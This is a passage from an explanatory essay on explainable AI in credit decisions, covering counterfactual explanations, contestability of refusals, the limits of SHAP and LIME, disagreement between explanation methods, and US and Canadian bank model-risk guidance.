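SHAP ranked first among the ten methods. The ranking held when Sovrano and colleagues changed the weights of the legal requirements by up to 0.2, but it also depends on the ratings, which are matters of judgement. They asked ChatGPT for initial ratings, then revised every one after reviewing the research. SHAP's perfect score for faithfulness seems generous, since the main reason it identifies for a decision can depend on the comparison group.

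Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't prove legal compliance. They rated only the information a method extracts, not how a company presents it. This may explain much of the conflict with the legal experts, who had to interpret the charts themselves. A bank could use SHAP to identify the important facts and then describe them in plain language.

### Explanation or justification

Górski argues that the law should require a justification based on legal and social norms, because technical explanations are mainly useful to developers. He thinks that presenting those explanations better would not solve the problem. He calls them a "regulatory fiction" for consumers, in which a company formally complies but tells consumers nothing they can use.

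Górski bases his argument on the distinction between how someone reaches a decision and how they justify it. We expect a judge to state the facts, the relevant law and the reasoning that connects them, not to tell us which neurons fired while she considered the case. If she relies on an expert, she can't justify her ruling just by saying that the expert decided. Similarly, Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should set out the facts and the legal and contractual rules that support its decision.

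He finds some support in European guidance on the GDPR, which recommends telling people why the categories of data used are relevant. He also notes that the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to explain the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic.

The customer in the earlier example may learn from a purely technical explanation that she was refused the contract because of her neighbourhood, but not whether the agency was entitled to consider it. Selbst and Barocas raised this problem.

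The argument for the technical reading is that a legally sound justification can still misstate why a decision was made. A bank could justify a refusal by citing an applicant's debts and its duty to lend responsibly, even if the model had refused her because of her address. Spamann and Klöhn's experiment suggested that human judges can also give reasons that misstate why they decided as they did.

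CK's case supports the technical reading. Her problem was that the agency's account didn't seem to match the assessment the phone operator had used, and a better legal argument for the refusal would not have revealed the mismatch. The CJEU's reference to the procedure and principles "actually applied" also fits this reading better, even though the court wanted the explanation in plain language.

Górski's proposal is more convincing as an addition to a technical explanation than as a replacement for one. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess applicants using financial information that is relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate. An applicant can argue that a lender broke this rule if it admits that her neighbourhood lowered her score, but not if its justification mentions only her debts.

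The risk would grow if lenders automated their justifications. Górski suggests that a language model, guided by a set of logical rules, could write them from the details of the case and the results of technical methods, though he acknowledges that such models can present false information as fact. The lender would then need to check each letter against the scoring model, because a letter attributing the decision to the applicant's debts could be just as convincing if the decision had been based on her address.

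## What an explanation of a single decision can prove

The EU court suggested telling an applicant how the result would have changed if her data had been different. This kind of explanation can show that the refusal was a mistake, but it is much better suited to helping her qualify next time. Researchers have also proved that common explanations of one decision can leave her unable to say anything certain about how the model would treat another application, including her next one.

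### The smallest change that would have been enough

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining a decision by stating what would have changed it, without describing the model. Their example is a letter telling an applicant that she was refused a loan because she earned £30,000 and would have got it if she had earned £45,000. They wanted people to receive such statements about any automated decision, favourable or not, to help them understand it, contest it or get a different one in future.

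To find a counterfactual, software searches for an altered application that reaches the required score and stays as close as possible to the original:

argmin over x′, max over λ, of [ λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

- x is the original application, and x′ is an altered version of it.
- f is the model, and y′ is the score that the applicant needs.
- d is the distance between the two applications.
- λ is the penalty for missing the required score. The software raises it and searches again until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

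Suppose a bank approves a loan if 2 × income − 3 × debt is at least 40, with both amounts in thousands. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 20 scores 80 − 60 = 20, so the bank refuses her. If d is the squared change in income plus the squared change in debt, the search goes like this:

| λ | Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41.7 | 17.4 | 31.3 |
| 1 | 42.9 | 15.7 | 38.6 |
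| 10 | 43.1 | 15.4 | 39.8 |

The nearest passing point is an income of about 43.1 and a debt of about 15.4. She would also have passed with an income of 50 and the same debt, since 100 − 60 = 40, or with the same income and a debt of about 13.3, since 80 − 40 = 40. All three statements are true, but she would have to do something different to act on each. If she has savings, she might be able to pay off 6,700 of debt this week, while a raise of 10,000 could take years.

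Calling one of these changes the smallest depends on how the bank measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each fact by its median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much that fact varies among applicants, and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

If the MAD is 15 for income and 5 for debt, three reasonable measures give three different answers:

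| Change | Straight-line distance | Sum of the changes | Sum after dividing by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income to 50 | 10.0 | 10.0 | **0.67** |
| Debt to 13.3 | 6.7 | **6.7** | 1.33 |
| Income to 43.1 and debt to 15.4 | **5.5** | 7.7 | 1.13 |

Wachter and colleagues found that the choice of distance measure made a large difference with a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance test scores and race. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3. To reach an average prediction, the search with a simple distance measure raised her grade average to 8.4, which is impossible. With the MAD measure, it left her grades unchanged and raised her test score to 34.9.

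For the two black students in the example, the search also changed their race to white, which is evidence that the model treated them differently because of race. The counterfactuals for the three white students came from the same model but didn't include race, so a letter that leaves race out is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

### Changing the facts or correcting them

If the applicant pays off some of her debt and applies again, she is seeking recourse. A counterfactual gives her a target, but it assumes that she can change one fact without affecting the others. If she changes careers to earn 50, a more complicated model might give her a lower score for being new to her job. The bank may also have replaced the model by the time she reapplies. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could promise her the loan if she meets the stated conditions within a fixed period.

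Contesting the refusal requires a different kind of evidence. Suppose the bank's record includes a loan she has already repaid, and her true debt is 12. She should have scored 80 − 36 = 44, so she wins her challenge once the bank corrects the record. She doesn't have to change her circumstances or criticise the rule. If her true debt were 15, the record would still be wrong, but her correct score would be 35 and the refusal would stand.

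A counterfactual can help her find the mistake. If the letter says that she would have passed with a debt of 13.3, she knows to check the debt record, and she knows that she would have passed if the true figure is below 13.3. If it says only that she needed an income of 50, she may never look at the debt. Wachter and colleagues point out that a company may hold thousands of records about someone, and that the right to correct them is hard to use without knowing which ones affected the decision. An applicant looking for errors therefore needs several counterfactuals that cover different facts, even if some concern things she could never change. She would still need her loan statement to prove that the bank made a mistake.

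### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that researchers have studied recourse in detail but have rarely defined what a successful challenge would have to show. They start from the bank's own aim, which is to lend to people who will repay. Since the bank can't see the future, it approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above a threshold:

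correct decision: approve if p(x) > τ

actual decision: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

- x is the applicant's true data, and x̃ is what the bank has on record.
- p is the true chance of repayment for people with given data, and p̂ is the model's estimate.
- τ is the threshold that the bank has chosen.

If these two decisions differ, the refusal is "epistemically contestable", meaning that the bank has misjudged what her data show. The refusal is "normatively contestable" if she would have repaid. This is a stronger ground for challenging it, but is usually impossible to prove in advance.

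Explanations can reveal decisions that look absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a deep decision tree, a model that applies a long series of yes-or-no tests, on a standard set of German loan applications. The tree rejected an applicant who had requested 1,344 but would have approved her if she had requested 38 more. LIME, which fits a simple model around one case, also gave the requested amount a positive weight, as though a larger loan made her a safer borrower.

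This evidence shows only that the model is wrong about somebody, so it may not win her the appeal. If two nearly identical applications deserve the same answer, one of the two decisions is a mistake, and it could be the approval. Suppose the bank lends when the model estimates at least a 50 percent chance of repayment, and the model doubles everyone's true chance. An applicant with a true chance of 20 percent gets an estimate of 40 percent and is refused. A very similar applicant with a true chance of 26 percent gets an estimate of 52 percent and a loan. The bank should have refused both, so the first applicant has no claim even though the decisions were inconsistent.

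A suspicious LIME weight proves even less. Suppose the model estimates an 80 percent chance of repayment for people whose true chance is 60 percent, and a 70 percent chance for people whose true chance is 65 percent. It ranks the two groups in the wrong order, but if the approval cutoff is below 60 percent, it still correctly approves everyone in both.

Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about anchors, which are rules that nearly always lead to the same decision for similar cases. In one of their examples, the model refused everyone with a low current account balance who wanted a loan for more than 31 months. An applicant might reply that large savings should outweigh both facts. If she is right, and enough similar people have large savings, a low balance and a request for a long loan, the model must be wrong about some of them, though not necessarily about her.

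All these arguments assume the applicant's intuition is correct, and it may not be. A bank can have good reason to treat two almost identical people differently if one is 17 and the other 18. The decision tree was also unusually bad. It got 68 percent of test cases right, while approving everyone would have got 70 percent right. A bank that tests its models might make fewer absurd decisions, but an absurd decision would still be weak evidence about any one applicant.

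### Evidence that could overturn the decision

Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence should persuade a bank to reverse a refusal. The simplest is an error in the applicant's data that changes the result, like the debt of 12. Their proof assumes that the model decides correctly when its data is correct. This is a strong assumption, but a bank can hardly reject it without casting doubt on its own model.

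They would let applicants look for such errors by viewing their data and running a limited number of altered applications through the model. They argue that the GDPR may already provide for this, although the EU court didn't give CK a right to test the formula used to score her.

The person affected could also present evidence the model never considered. A student accused of cheating by an algorithm might produce her handwritten notes and earlier drafts. A loan applicant might produce a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that ideal models make no more mistakes on average when they use more evidence. If all mistakes count equally, this holds only when the decision threshold is 50 percent. For a bank with a stricter threshold, it holds only if a bad loan counts as worse than a wrong refusal. In practice, the bank also has no model for reading job contracts,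 so the applicant has to negotiate with a person.

Their most ambitious proposal builds on the Rashomon set, the group of models that fit the same data about equally well. They would have the bank train many such models by varying equally reasonable choices, such as the random starting point, and tell the applicant how they split. They prove that

chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve, share that refuse)

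if her data are correct and the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. For example, if 30 of 100 models approve her and 70 refuse, the chance is at least 30 percent.

This bound is the chance that a model picked at random gets her case wrong, before anyone knows which model the bank picked. It doesn't mean that her refusal has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, because if refusal is the correct decision, the 30 approving models are wrong and the model that refused her was right. Still, the split shows that the bank's method can't reliably settle her case, which seems a good reason for a person to review it.

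Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that all this could be expensive and expose trade secrets. They reply that a right to contest is of little use without evidence, and that a bank that can't provide any should perhaps not automate the decision. They also assume that the bank wants to correct its mistakes, though some banks may prefer not to spend money looking for them.

### What an explanation rules out

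An applicant usually wants to know about more than the decision she has already received. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask whether an explanation of one decision tells her anything about the model's other decisions. In the version of 30 November 2026, they define this by comparing two sets of models:

F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

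F_explain = { g in F_predict : the explanation is also valid for g at x₀ }

- x₀ is her application, and f is the bank's model.
- F contains every model that she thinks the bank might be using, such as all decision trees.
- F_predict contains the models that would have given her the same score.
- F_explain contains those that would also fit the explanation she received.

Suppose we pick some other people at random. The explanation is informative if it has some chance of ruling out a combination of predictions for them that was possible before. With two people, for example, the bank might have approved both, only the first, only the second, or neither. If all four outcomes are still possible after the explanation, whichever people we pick, she has learned nothing about how the model treats them.

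A faithful explanation can fail this test. "We refused you because your score was 20" matches the model perfectly but adds nothing to the score. A counterfactual can fail too. Suppose the bank tells our applicant that she would have passed with an income of 50, but doesn't reveal its formula. Another model might approve people with a debt of 20 only if their income is between 49 and 51:

| Income | Debt | The bank's formula | The other model |
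|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | Refused | Refused |
| 50 | 20 | Approved | Approved |
| 52 | 20 | Approved | Refused |

Both models fit everything the bank has told her, so she can't be sure of getting the loan if her income rises to 52. The other model looks perverse, but the German decision tree that required an applicant to borrow 38 more behaved in much the same way.

Günther and colleagues prove that this problem affects several common methods when the model can be arbitrarily complex, and that limits on the model can solve it:

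| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (how fast the score changes with each input) | All differentiable functions, even if the gradient has a maximum size | Functions whose gradient has a maximum size and can't change too quickly |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth, and sums of such trees with one input each | Decision trees with a maximum depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees with a maximum depth |
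| Anchor without exceptions | – | Decision trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | Decision trees of any depth, continuous functions and differentiable functions | Trees with a maximum depth, and functions whose score can't change too quickly if the bank also reports the counterfactual's score |
| Closest counterfactual | – | Decision trees of any depth, continuous functions and differentiable functions |

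The closest counterfactual is informative because it rules out every closer one. If the nearest passing point is an income of 43.1 and a debt of 15.4, the model refuses everyone whose income and debt put them less than 5.5 away from our applicant. If she also knows that the boundary between approval and refusal is a straight line, she can work out the whole boundary, because it runs through that point at right angles to the shortest path from her position. But most software finds a close counterfactual without proving that it is the closest, so in practice she can't rely on either conclusion.

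A limit on how quickly the score can change also helps. Suppose the bank guarantees that its score never changes by more than 4 points per thousand of distance, and tells her that she would have scored 50 with an income of 55 thousand. That score is 10 points above the pass mark of 40, so everyone within 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 thousand of that point must also pass. An income of 50 thousand would have given her exactly 40 points, with no margin for error. A counterfactual with an income slightly above the minimum can therefore be safer to follow than one with the minimum itself.

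SHAP values, which divide a score among the inputs, fail for a different reason. They depend on the average score and on the scores of people who share at least one exact value with the applicant, such as the same income. A deep enough decision tree can be altered to give different predictions for any other sample of people without changing her SHAP values. SHAP values for a thousand applicants wouldn't solve this, because the result holds for any finite number of explanations.

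Under these standards, an explanation counts as uninformative if it can't rule anything out with certainty, even if it makes some models much less likely. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic evidence for future research. But the standards are lenient about how much an explanation must rule out. Even a little is enough, so an explanation can pass without being useful. A tree with three levels of questions can give at most eight different scores, so an applicant learns a lot from knowing its maximum depth. The German tree had 16 levels, enough for 65,536 different scores, so she would have learned almost nothing from knowing that.

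The promise suggested by Wachter and colleagues would avoid much of this problem, because the applicant could rely on the bank's commitment instead of inferring how the model behaves. The promise would need to cover a range, such as any income of 50 or more with a debt of 20 or less. Otherwise, the bank could still refuse her if she earned 52.

### The same attribution from opposite models

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) had already presented a related result for feature attribution methods that, like SHAP, are both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score. It is linear if its numbers for the sum of two models equal the sum of its numbers for each model.

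A model with a single input shows the problem. Suppose a third of applicants earn 30, a third earn 40 and a third earn 50:

| Income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An applicant with an income of 40 gets a score of 0.4 under either model, 0.1 below average, so income has an attribution of −0.1 in both. But a raise would help her under model A and hurt her under model B. The attribution correctly describes how she compares with the average, but she would be wrong to treat it as advice.

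Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any attribution if the set of possible models is rich enough. A test that relies only on the attribution can't tell the two models apart, so it does no better than random guessing. This limit doesn't apply to every bank. If the bank guarantees that a higher income never lowers the score, model B is impossible. But then she knows a raise won't hurt because of the guarantee, not the SHAP value.

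*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions which give each input a separate number can fail to represent even very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. It proposes giving the group a single number instead. A lender might then tell an applicant that her debt and income together caused the refusal, without saying how much each contributed.

An attribution also doesn't prove that a fact is related to repayment. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews research showing that SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals can all give importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical link to the outcome. Suppose only regular pay predicts repayment, but the bank records total income and bonuses. A good model would subtract the bonus from the total. Its explanation might then list a large bonus as a reason for refusal, although people with bonuses are no more likely to default.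 The explanation would be faithful to the model, but the applicant could easily misunderstand why the bonus mattered.

### When methods disagree

Different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanations at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. They cared less about the exact numbers than about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the score. One had seen two explanations that disagreed on whether bankruptcy counted for or against granting a loan.

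Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four sets of data. Two of their measures are

feature agreement = inputs that appear in both top-k lists ÷ k

rank agreement = inputs that appear in both lists at the same position ÷ k

For example, if one method lists a defendant's previous crimes, age and sex, and another lists age, previous crimes and sex, their feature agreement is 3/3 but their rank agreement is only 1/3.

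The amount of disagreement varied widely. One test compared six methods on a neural network that predicted defendants' COMPAS risk categories from seven facts. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so facts near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement was below 0.1 in most cases. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which regions of a photograph mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient-based methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

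Disagreement doesn't prove that either method is wrong, because they may measure different things. In our loan formula, one more unit of debt lowers the score by 3 and one more unit of income raises it by 2, so a gradient method ranks debt first. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 60 and a debt of 18. SHAP gives our applicant 2 × (40 − 60) = −40 for income and −3 × (20 − 18) = −6 for debt, so it ranks income first. The gradient shows which fact has more effect per unit, and SHAP shows which accounts for more of the gap between her score and the average applicant's.

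Data scientists don't seem to have a reliable way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed another 25 people, about half of them academics, pairs of explanations for the same prediction. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose SHAP 67 percent of the time it was an option, and a method called gradient × input 7 percent of the time. They often justified their choice by the method's theory or how recent it was, or said one explanation matched their intuition better.

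Of the 14 people in the paper's sample, 86 percent either used arbitrary rules of thumb to resolve disagreements in their own work or didn't know how to resolve them. Such a small sample is weak evidence about the profession as a whole. But a bank that has to give one main reason in a letter could choose among several defensible ones, and whoever supplies an explanation can also manipulate it.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them more often. This could make explanations less confusing, but two methods can agree and both mislead. SHAP and any other complete method would agree about models A and B above, but the applicant still wouldn't know whether a raise would help.

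### What developers can do with a weak clue

Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still help people explore data and find faults in a model. Developers need less proof because they can test what an explanation suggests. When LIME highlighted snow in photographs of wolves, a developer could have checked whether the model relied on snow by running it on pictures of huskies in snow. If the suspicion is wrong, the developer loses some time, while an applicant who follows bad advice may lose a year.

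Knowing that there is an error somewhere near a decision also helps a developer more than it helps the applicant. The tree that would have approved her if she had asked to borrow 38 more needs fixing whether its mistake was the refusal or the approval. A developer could limit the tree's depth, retrain it and check whether the oddity has gone.

This is a strong defence of explanations, but it depends on developers following up the surprising ones. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, one participant noticed that gradient × input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might be a sign of biased data. A developer who preferred whichever explanation matched their intuition could easily have ignored that explanation. It would be better to rerun the model with only the defendant's race changed.

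A bank employee reviewing a refusal can do the same. If the applicant proves that her debt is 12, the employee can enter the correct figure and rerun the model without deciding whether SHAP or LIME better explained the refusal.

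## Explaining a model to a bank examiner

A bank examiner has a broader job than an employee who reviews one refused loan, because the model may have decided a hundred thousand applications by the time she arrives. She wants evidence that the model works as a whole, that the bank knows where it goes wrong, and that someone there can change it or switch it off. The bank should explain individual refusals to customers in their denial letters.

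Banks call this work model risk management. The main American description of it is the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued on 17 April 2026 by the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks.

### One credit model, from design to monitoring

Suppose a bank builds a boosted-tree model to estimate the chance that a borrower will default on a personal loan within a year. The developers start by writing down what the model is for and why they chose its data and method. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which grew out of discussions among banks in an OCC working group, lists the usual inputs, including payment history, length of credit history and the share of available credit already in use.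 The statement of purpose matters if the bank later uses the model to set credit limits, because the developers never tested it for that and the agencies advise the bank to consider more analysis.

Reviewers then try to find fault with the model, a process the agencies call "effective challenge". They need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get the model changed. They ask whether the model's design makes sense. They could read the weights of a logistic regression, but not the combined logic of several hundred trees. For some models, the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical than examining the theory behind the design. Explanation methods enter bank supervision mainly at this point.

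The reviewers need global explanations, and a common one is the partial dependence curve. To draw it for income, software gives every applicant the same income, leaves their other facts alone, and averages the model's estimates:

PD(v) = (1/N) Σ f(v, zᵢ)

- v is the income given to everyone.
- N is the number of applicants.
- f is the model.
- zᵢ is everything else in application i.

Suppose half the applicants have permanent jobs and half are contractors, and the model estimates these chances of default:

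| | Income of 40 | Income of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent job | 6% | 4% |
| Contractor | 6% | 8% |
| Average (the curve) | 6% | 6% |

The flat curve could mislead a reviewer into thinking that the model ignores income. Averaging the absolute SHAP values for income across all applicants would reveal the mistake, because the result is 0.5 percentage points instead of zero if all four combinations are equally common. But this average doesn't show that income works in opposite directions for the two groups. To see that, reviewers have to draw a separate curve for each group. They can then ask the developers why a better-paid contractor should be a worse risk.

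The bank also compares the model's predictions with what borrowers did. Before launch it can use old loans that the developers held back, and afterwards it can use new ones. With invented figures, the comparison might look like this:

| Predicted default rate | Loans | Expected defaults | Defaults in a normal year | Defaults in a recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000 | 50 | 47 | 110 |
| 4% | 3,000 | 120 | 126 | 250 |
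| 10% | 2,000 | 200 | 205 | 390 |
| Total | 10,000 | 370 | 378 | 750 |

If borrowers default independently, the total should typically vary by about 19 by chance (the square root of the sum of n × p × (1 − p) over the three rows), so the normal year is no cause for concern. In the recession, the model still ranks the three groups correctly, but the bank has twice as many defaults as it planned for. A ranking measure such as AUC could fail to show this. FinRegLab likewise notes that scores rank borrowers by relative risk, while the actual likelihood of default changes with the economy.

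Monitoring means repeating such comparisons and checking whether the applicants, the products or the market have changed. When results fall outside its set limits, the bank may adjust or rebuild the model. Banks also commonly keep an inventory of their models and a record of the problems reviewers found. An examiner can read these and ask what the bank did about each problem.

Explaining a model is harder when the bank buys it, because the vendor may withhold the code, the data and the method. Regulators still expect the bank to understand the design. LIME and similar methods can help because they need only the model's outputs, but the bank would have trouble checking their results independently.

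### What the regulators loosened

The April guidance replaced guidance that American banks had followed since 4 April 2011, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The new number is SR 26-2, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (Bulletin 2026-13, 2026) rescinded the earlier guidance for the banks it supervises.

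Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* describes the new guidance as keeping the core of the 2011 framework but taking a more proportional and less prescriptive approach to validation, governance and bought-in models. The law firm Davis Polk calls it "more principles-based". For example, under SR 11-7, banks were supposed to review each model at least once a year, but the timing now depends on the model. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it.

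The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of an effort to "reduce unnecessary burden". Some of this is sensible, since a model that forecasts how many forms a branch will print doesn't need the same scrutiny as one used to decide mortgage applications. But the agencies also state that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for failing to follow the guidance, though they can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner who thinks a bank doesn't understand its credit model therefore has to show more than a departure from the guidance.

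The agencies also narrowed their definition of model risk, from the potential for "adverse consequences" in 2011 to the potential for "adverse financial consequences" now. Under the new definition, a model's wrongful refusal of a creditworthy applicant counts as model risk only to the extent that it costs the bank money.

Their largest omission, made in a footnote, is generative AI (systems such as language models that produce text or other content) and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own). The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls. The boosted-tree model is covered, but a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and recommends a decision is not, although it is much harder to explain. An article in American Banker complained that this left bankers to sort out many AI concerns themselves.

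### The OCC's framework and its critics

The OCC filled part of this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its own examiners, which applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order. The OCC (2026) discloses that it used AI to help prepare the document, which a person then reviewed and edited. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that they don't have to assess themselves against it.

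The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow. A bank may rate a system's risk by what it can do and how closely people supervise it, rather than by how sophisticated it is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This is a reasonable way to rank risks, and it makes explainability less central. None of the framework's sixteen components is devoted to explainability. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists it as one of several factors in rating a system, including whether a decision can be reversed. But the OCC acknowledges that opacity may make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a violation, and that a bank's legal obligations stay the same.

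Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework on 23 November in a statement posted by Targeted News Service, saying in the headline that it "Leaves Borrowers Behind". According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group objected that the OCC had not addressed the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. Evan LeFlore, who directs its work on AI, asked how a bank that can't explain a denial can claim its processes are credible. A week earlier, the group had called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models.

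The OCC could reply that lenders must already give reasons for a refusal, and that most credit scores come from conventional models, which the April guidance covers. But that guidance doesn't mention discrimination or denial letters. FinRegLab's framework has a chapter on denial letters but omits detailed discussion of fair lending because regulators were amending the requirements. An examiner would find little advice in either document on how a model treats different groups.

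Phillip Basil, also of Better Markets, complained that the framework skips the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. This seems slightly overstated, since according to Morrison Foerster's summary they "may" assign responsibilities and receive information about important uses of AI, though they don't have to. Basil also complained that the OCC is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk, and the text supports him. The OCC tells examiners not to treat it as one and doesn't require a separate AI risk appetite, meaning a limit on how much AI risk to accept. But according to Morrison Foerster's summary, the board may set one.

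### Accepting a model that nobody can explain

Canada's banking and insurance regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline's definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning, with no American-style exception for generative systems. Institutions must rate the risk of each model and manage the riskier ones more strictly throughout their use. E-23 doesn't ban models that people can't explain, so a Canadian bank could in principle use one if its other controls matched the risk.

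In *Managing Explanations* (2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio, Restoy and Yong argue that most existing rules on models require explainability only by implication, and that banks may struggle to comply when they use complex AI. They argue that methods such as SHAP and LIME don't solve the problem because the results can be inaccurate or unstable. They suggest that supervisors could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank manages the risks properly. The institute is part of the Bank for International Settlements and helps supervisors around the world, but its papers are not binding.

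They are more cautious about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Supervisors could restrict opaque models to certain kinds of risk, or set a floor under their results. Suppose a standard formula requires 100 million in capital and the floor is 72.5 percent of that. If the bank's model calculates only 50 million, the bank must still hold 72.5 million. The floor limits the damage if the model is wrong, so nobody has to know why its answer was so low.

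A supervisor can require a bank to hold extra capital in case a model is too optimistic about borrowers. This is a convincing way to protect depositors, but it does nothing for applicants whom the model has wrongly refused, and they have no obvious equivalent protection.

### When results can replace an explanation

In some parts of banking, testing a model's results is enough. A model that predicts how much cash each cash machine will dispense over a weekend makes thousands of predictions, and the bank can check them all by Monday. Each mistake costs the bank little, and the next weekend will probably resemble the last. An explanation might help the developers improve the model, but an examiner hardly needs one.

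Credit is different because a bank sees repayment results only for the loans it makes. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people because its model estimates that 30 percent of them would default, when the true figure is 5 percent. None of them gets a loan, so the bank collects no default records that would reveal the error. It could find the error by lending to a random 200 of them. It would expect 60 defaults and see about ten. This is still outcome testing, but the bank has to risk money on people it would normally refuse. The problem is worst for people with little credit history. FinRegLab cites an estimate that about 12.5 percent of American adults lacked enough data in 2020 for the most common scoring models to score them.

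The method also works poorly for rare events. Suppose a model predicts that one in 1,000 large business loans will default each year, when the true rate is three in 1,000. A bank with 1,000 such loans has about a 20 percent chance of seeing at most one default in a year, which would make the model look accurate. After ten years the error would be clear, with about 30 defaults instead of ten, but by then the bank would probably have replaced the model. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC's framework covers monitoring for infrequent events that could cause serious harm. Such monitoring can catch an event quickly, but it can't establish beforehand how likely the event was. To assess that likelihood, reviewers have to examine the model's assumptions and test it on hypothetical extreme cases.

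The best argument for a global explanation is that conditions change. FinRegLab warns that a model's performance may deteriorate rapidly during an event such as a pandemic. In 2020, American lenders who let borrowers postpone payments generally had to keep reporting the accounts as current, so many people's credit records looked healthier than their finances. A reviewer who knew that a model relied heavily on recent payments could have predicted trouble at once, instead of waiting for defaults to appear in the results. A rough explanation would be enough for this, as it is for a developer looking for faults.

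Accuracy tests can even reward discrimination through proxies. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared models on 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe. None used sensitive facts such as ethnicity. He measured disparity by dividing the rate of favourable decisions for a disadvantaged group by the rate for everyone else, so 1 means equal treatment:

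| | AUC | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |

A ratio of 0.58 means that the lender approves only 29 of every 100 applicants from the disadvantaged group if it approves 50 of every 100 others. A bank that tested only accuracy would choose the neural network. The logistic regression is easy to read, but it also treated the groups unequally. Alcarva reduced the disparity by giving different weights to the training cases, which raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by only 1.1 points.

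He found this disparity by comparing decisions, without explaining any of them. Testing outputs can therefore reveal discrimination if the bank compares groups as well as counting defaults. An explanation is more useful afterwards, for finding the inputs responsible and deciding whether the lender has a good reason to use them. A difference in approval rates might reflect a real difference in ability to repay, or it might come from something like the rental records in the Federal Reserve warning reported by PYMNTS.

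An American examiner may have trouble even getting a comparison by race. Except for mortgages, lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race, so for most consumer loans somebody has to estimate it from surnames and addresses.

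## Language models that explain their own answers

American regulators left language models out of their 2026 guidance on bank models, although no other kind of AI gives reasons so readily. A lender that scores applicants with a boosted-tree model needs a method such as SHAP to find out why an applicant failed, and someone must then turn the numbers into a letter. A benefits office can give a claimant's file to a language model and ask for a decision and a letter together, and the letter will discuss her savings and rent in ordinary sentences.

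Language models' written explanations of their own answers seem to meet the CJEU's demand for concise and intelligible explanations. But the court also required explanations to be faithful, and a well-written paragraph can be plausible without being faithful.

### Reasons before the answer and after it

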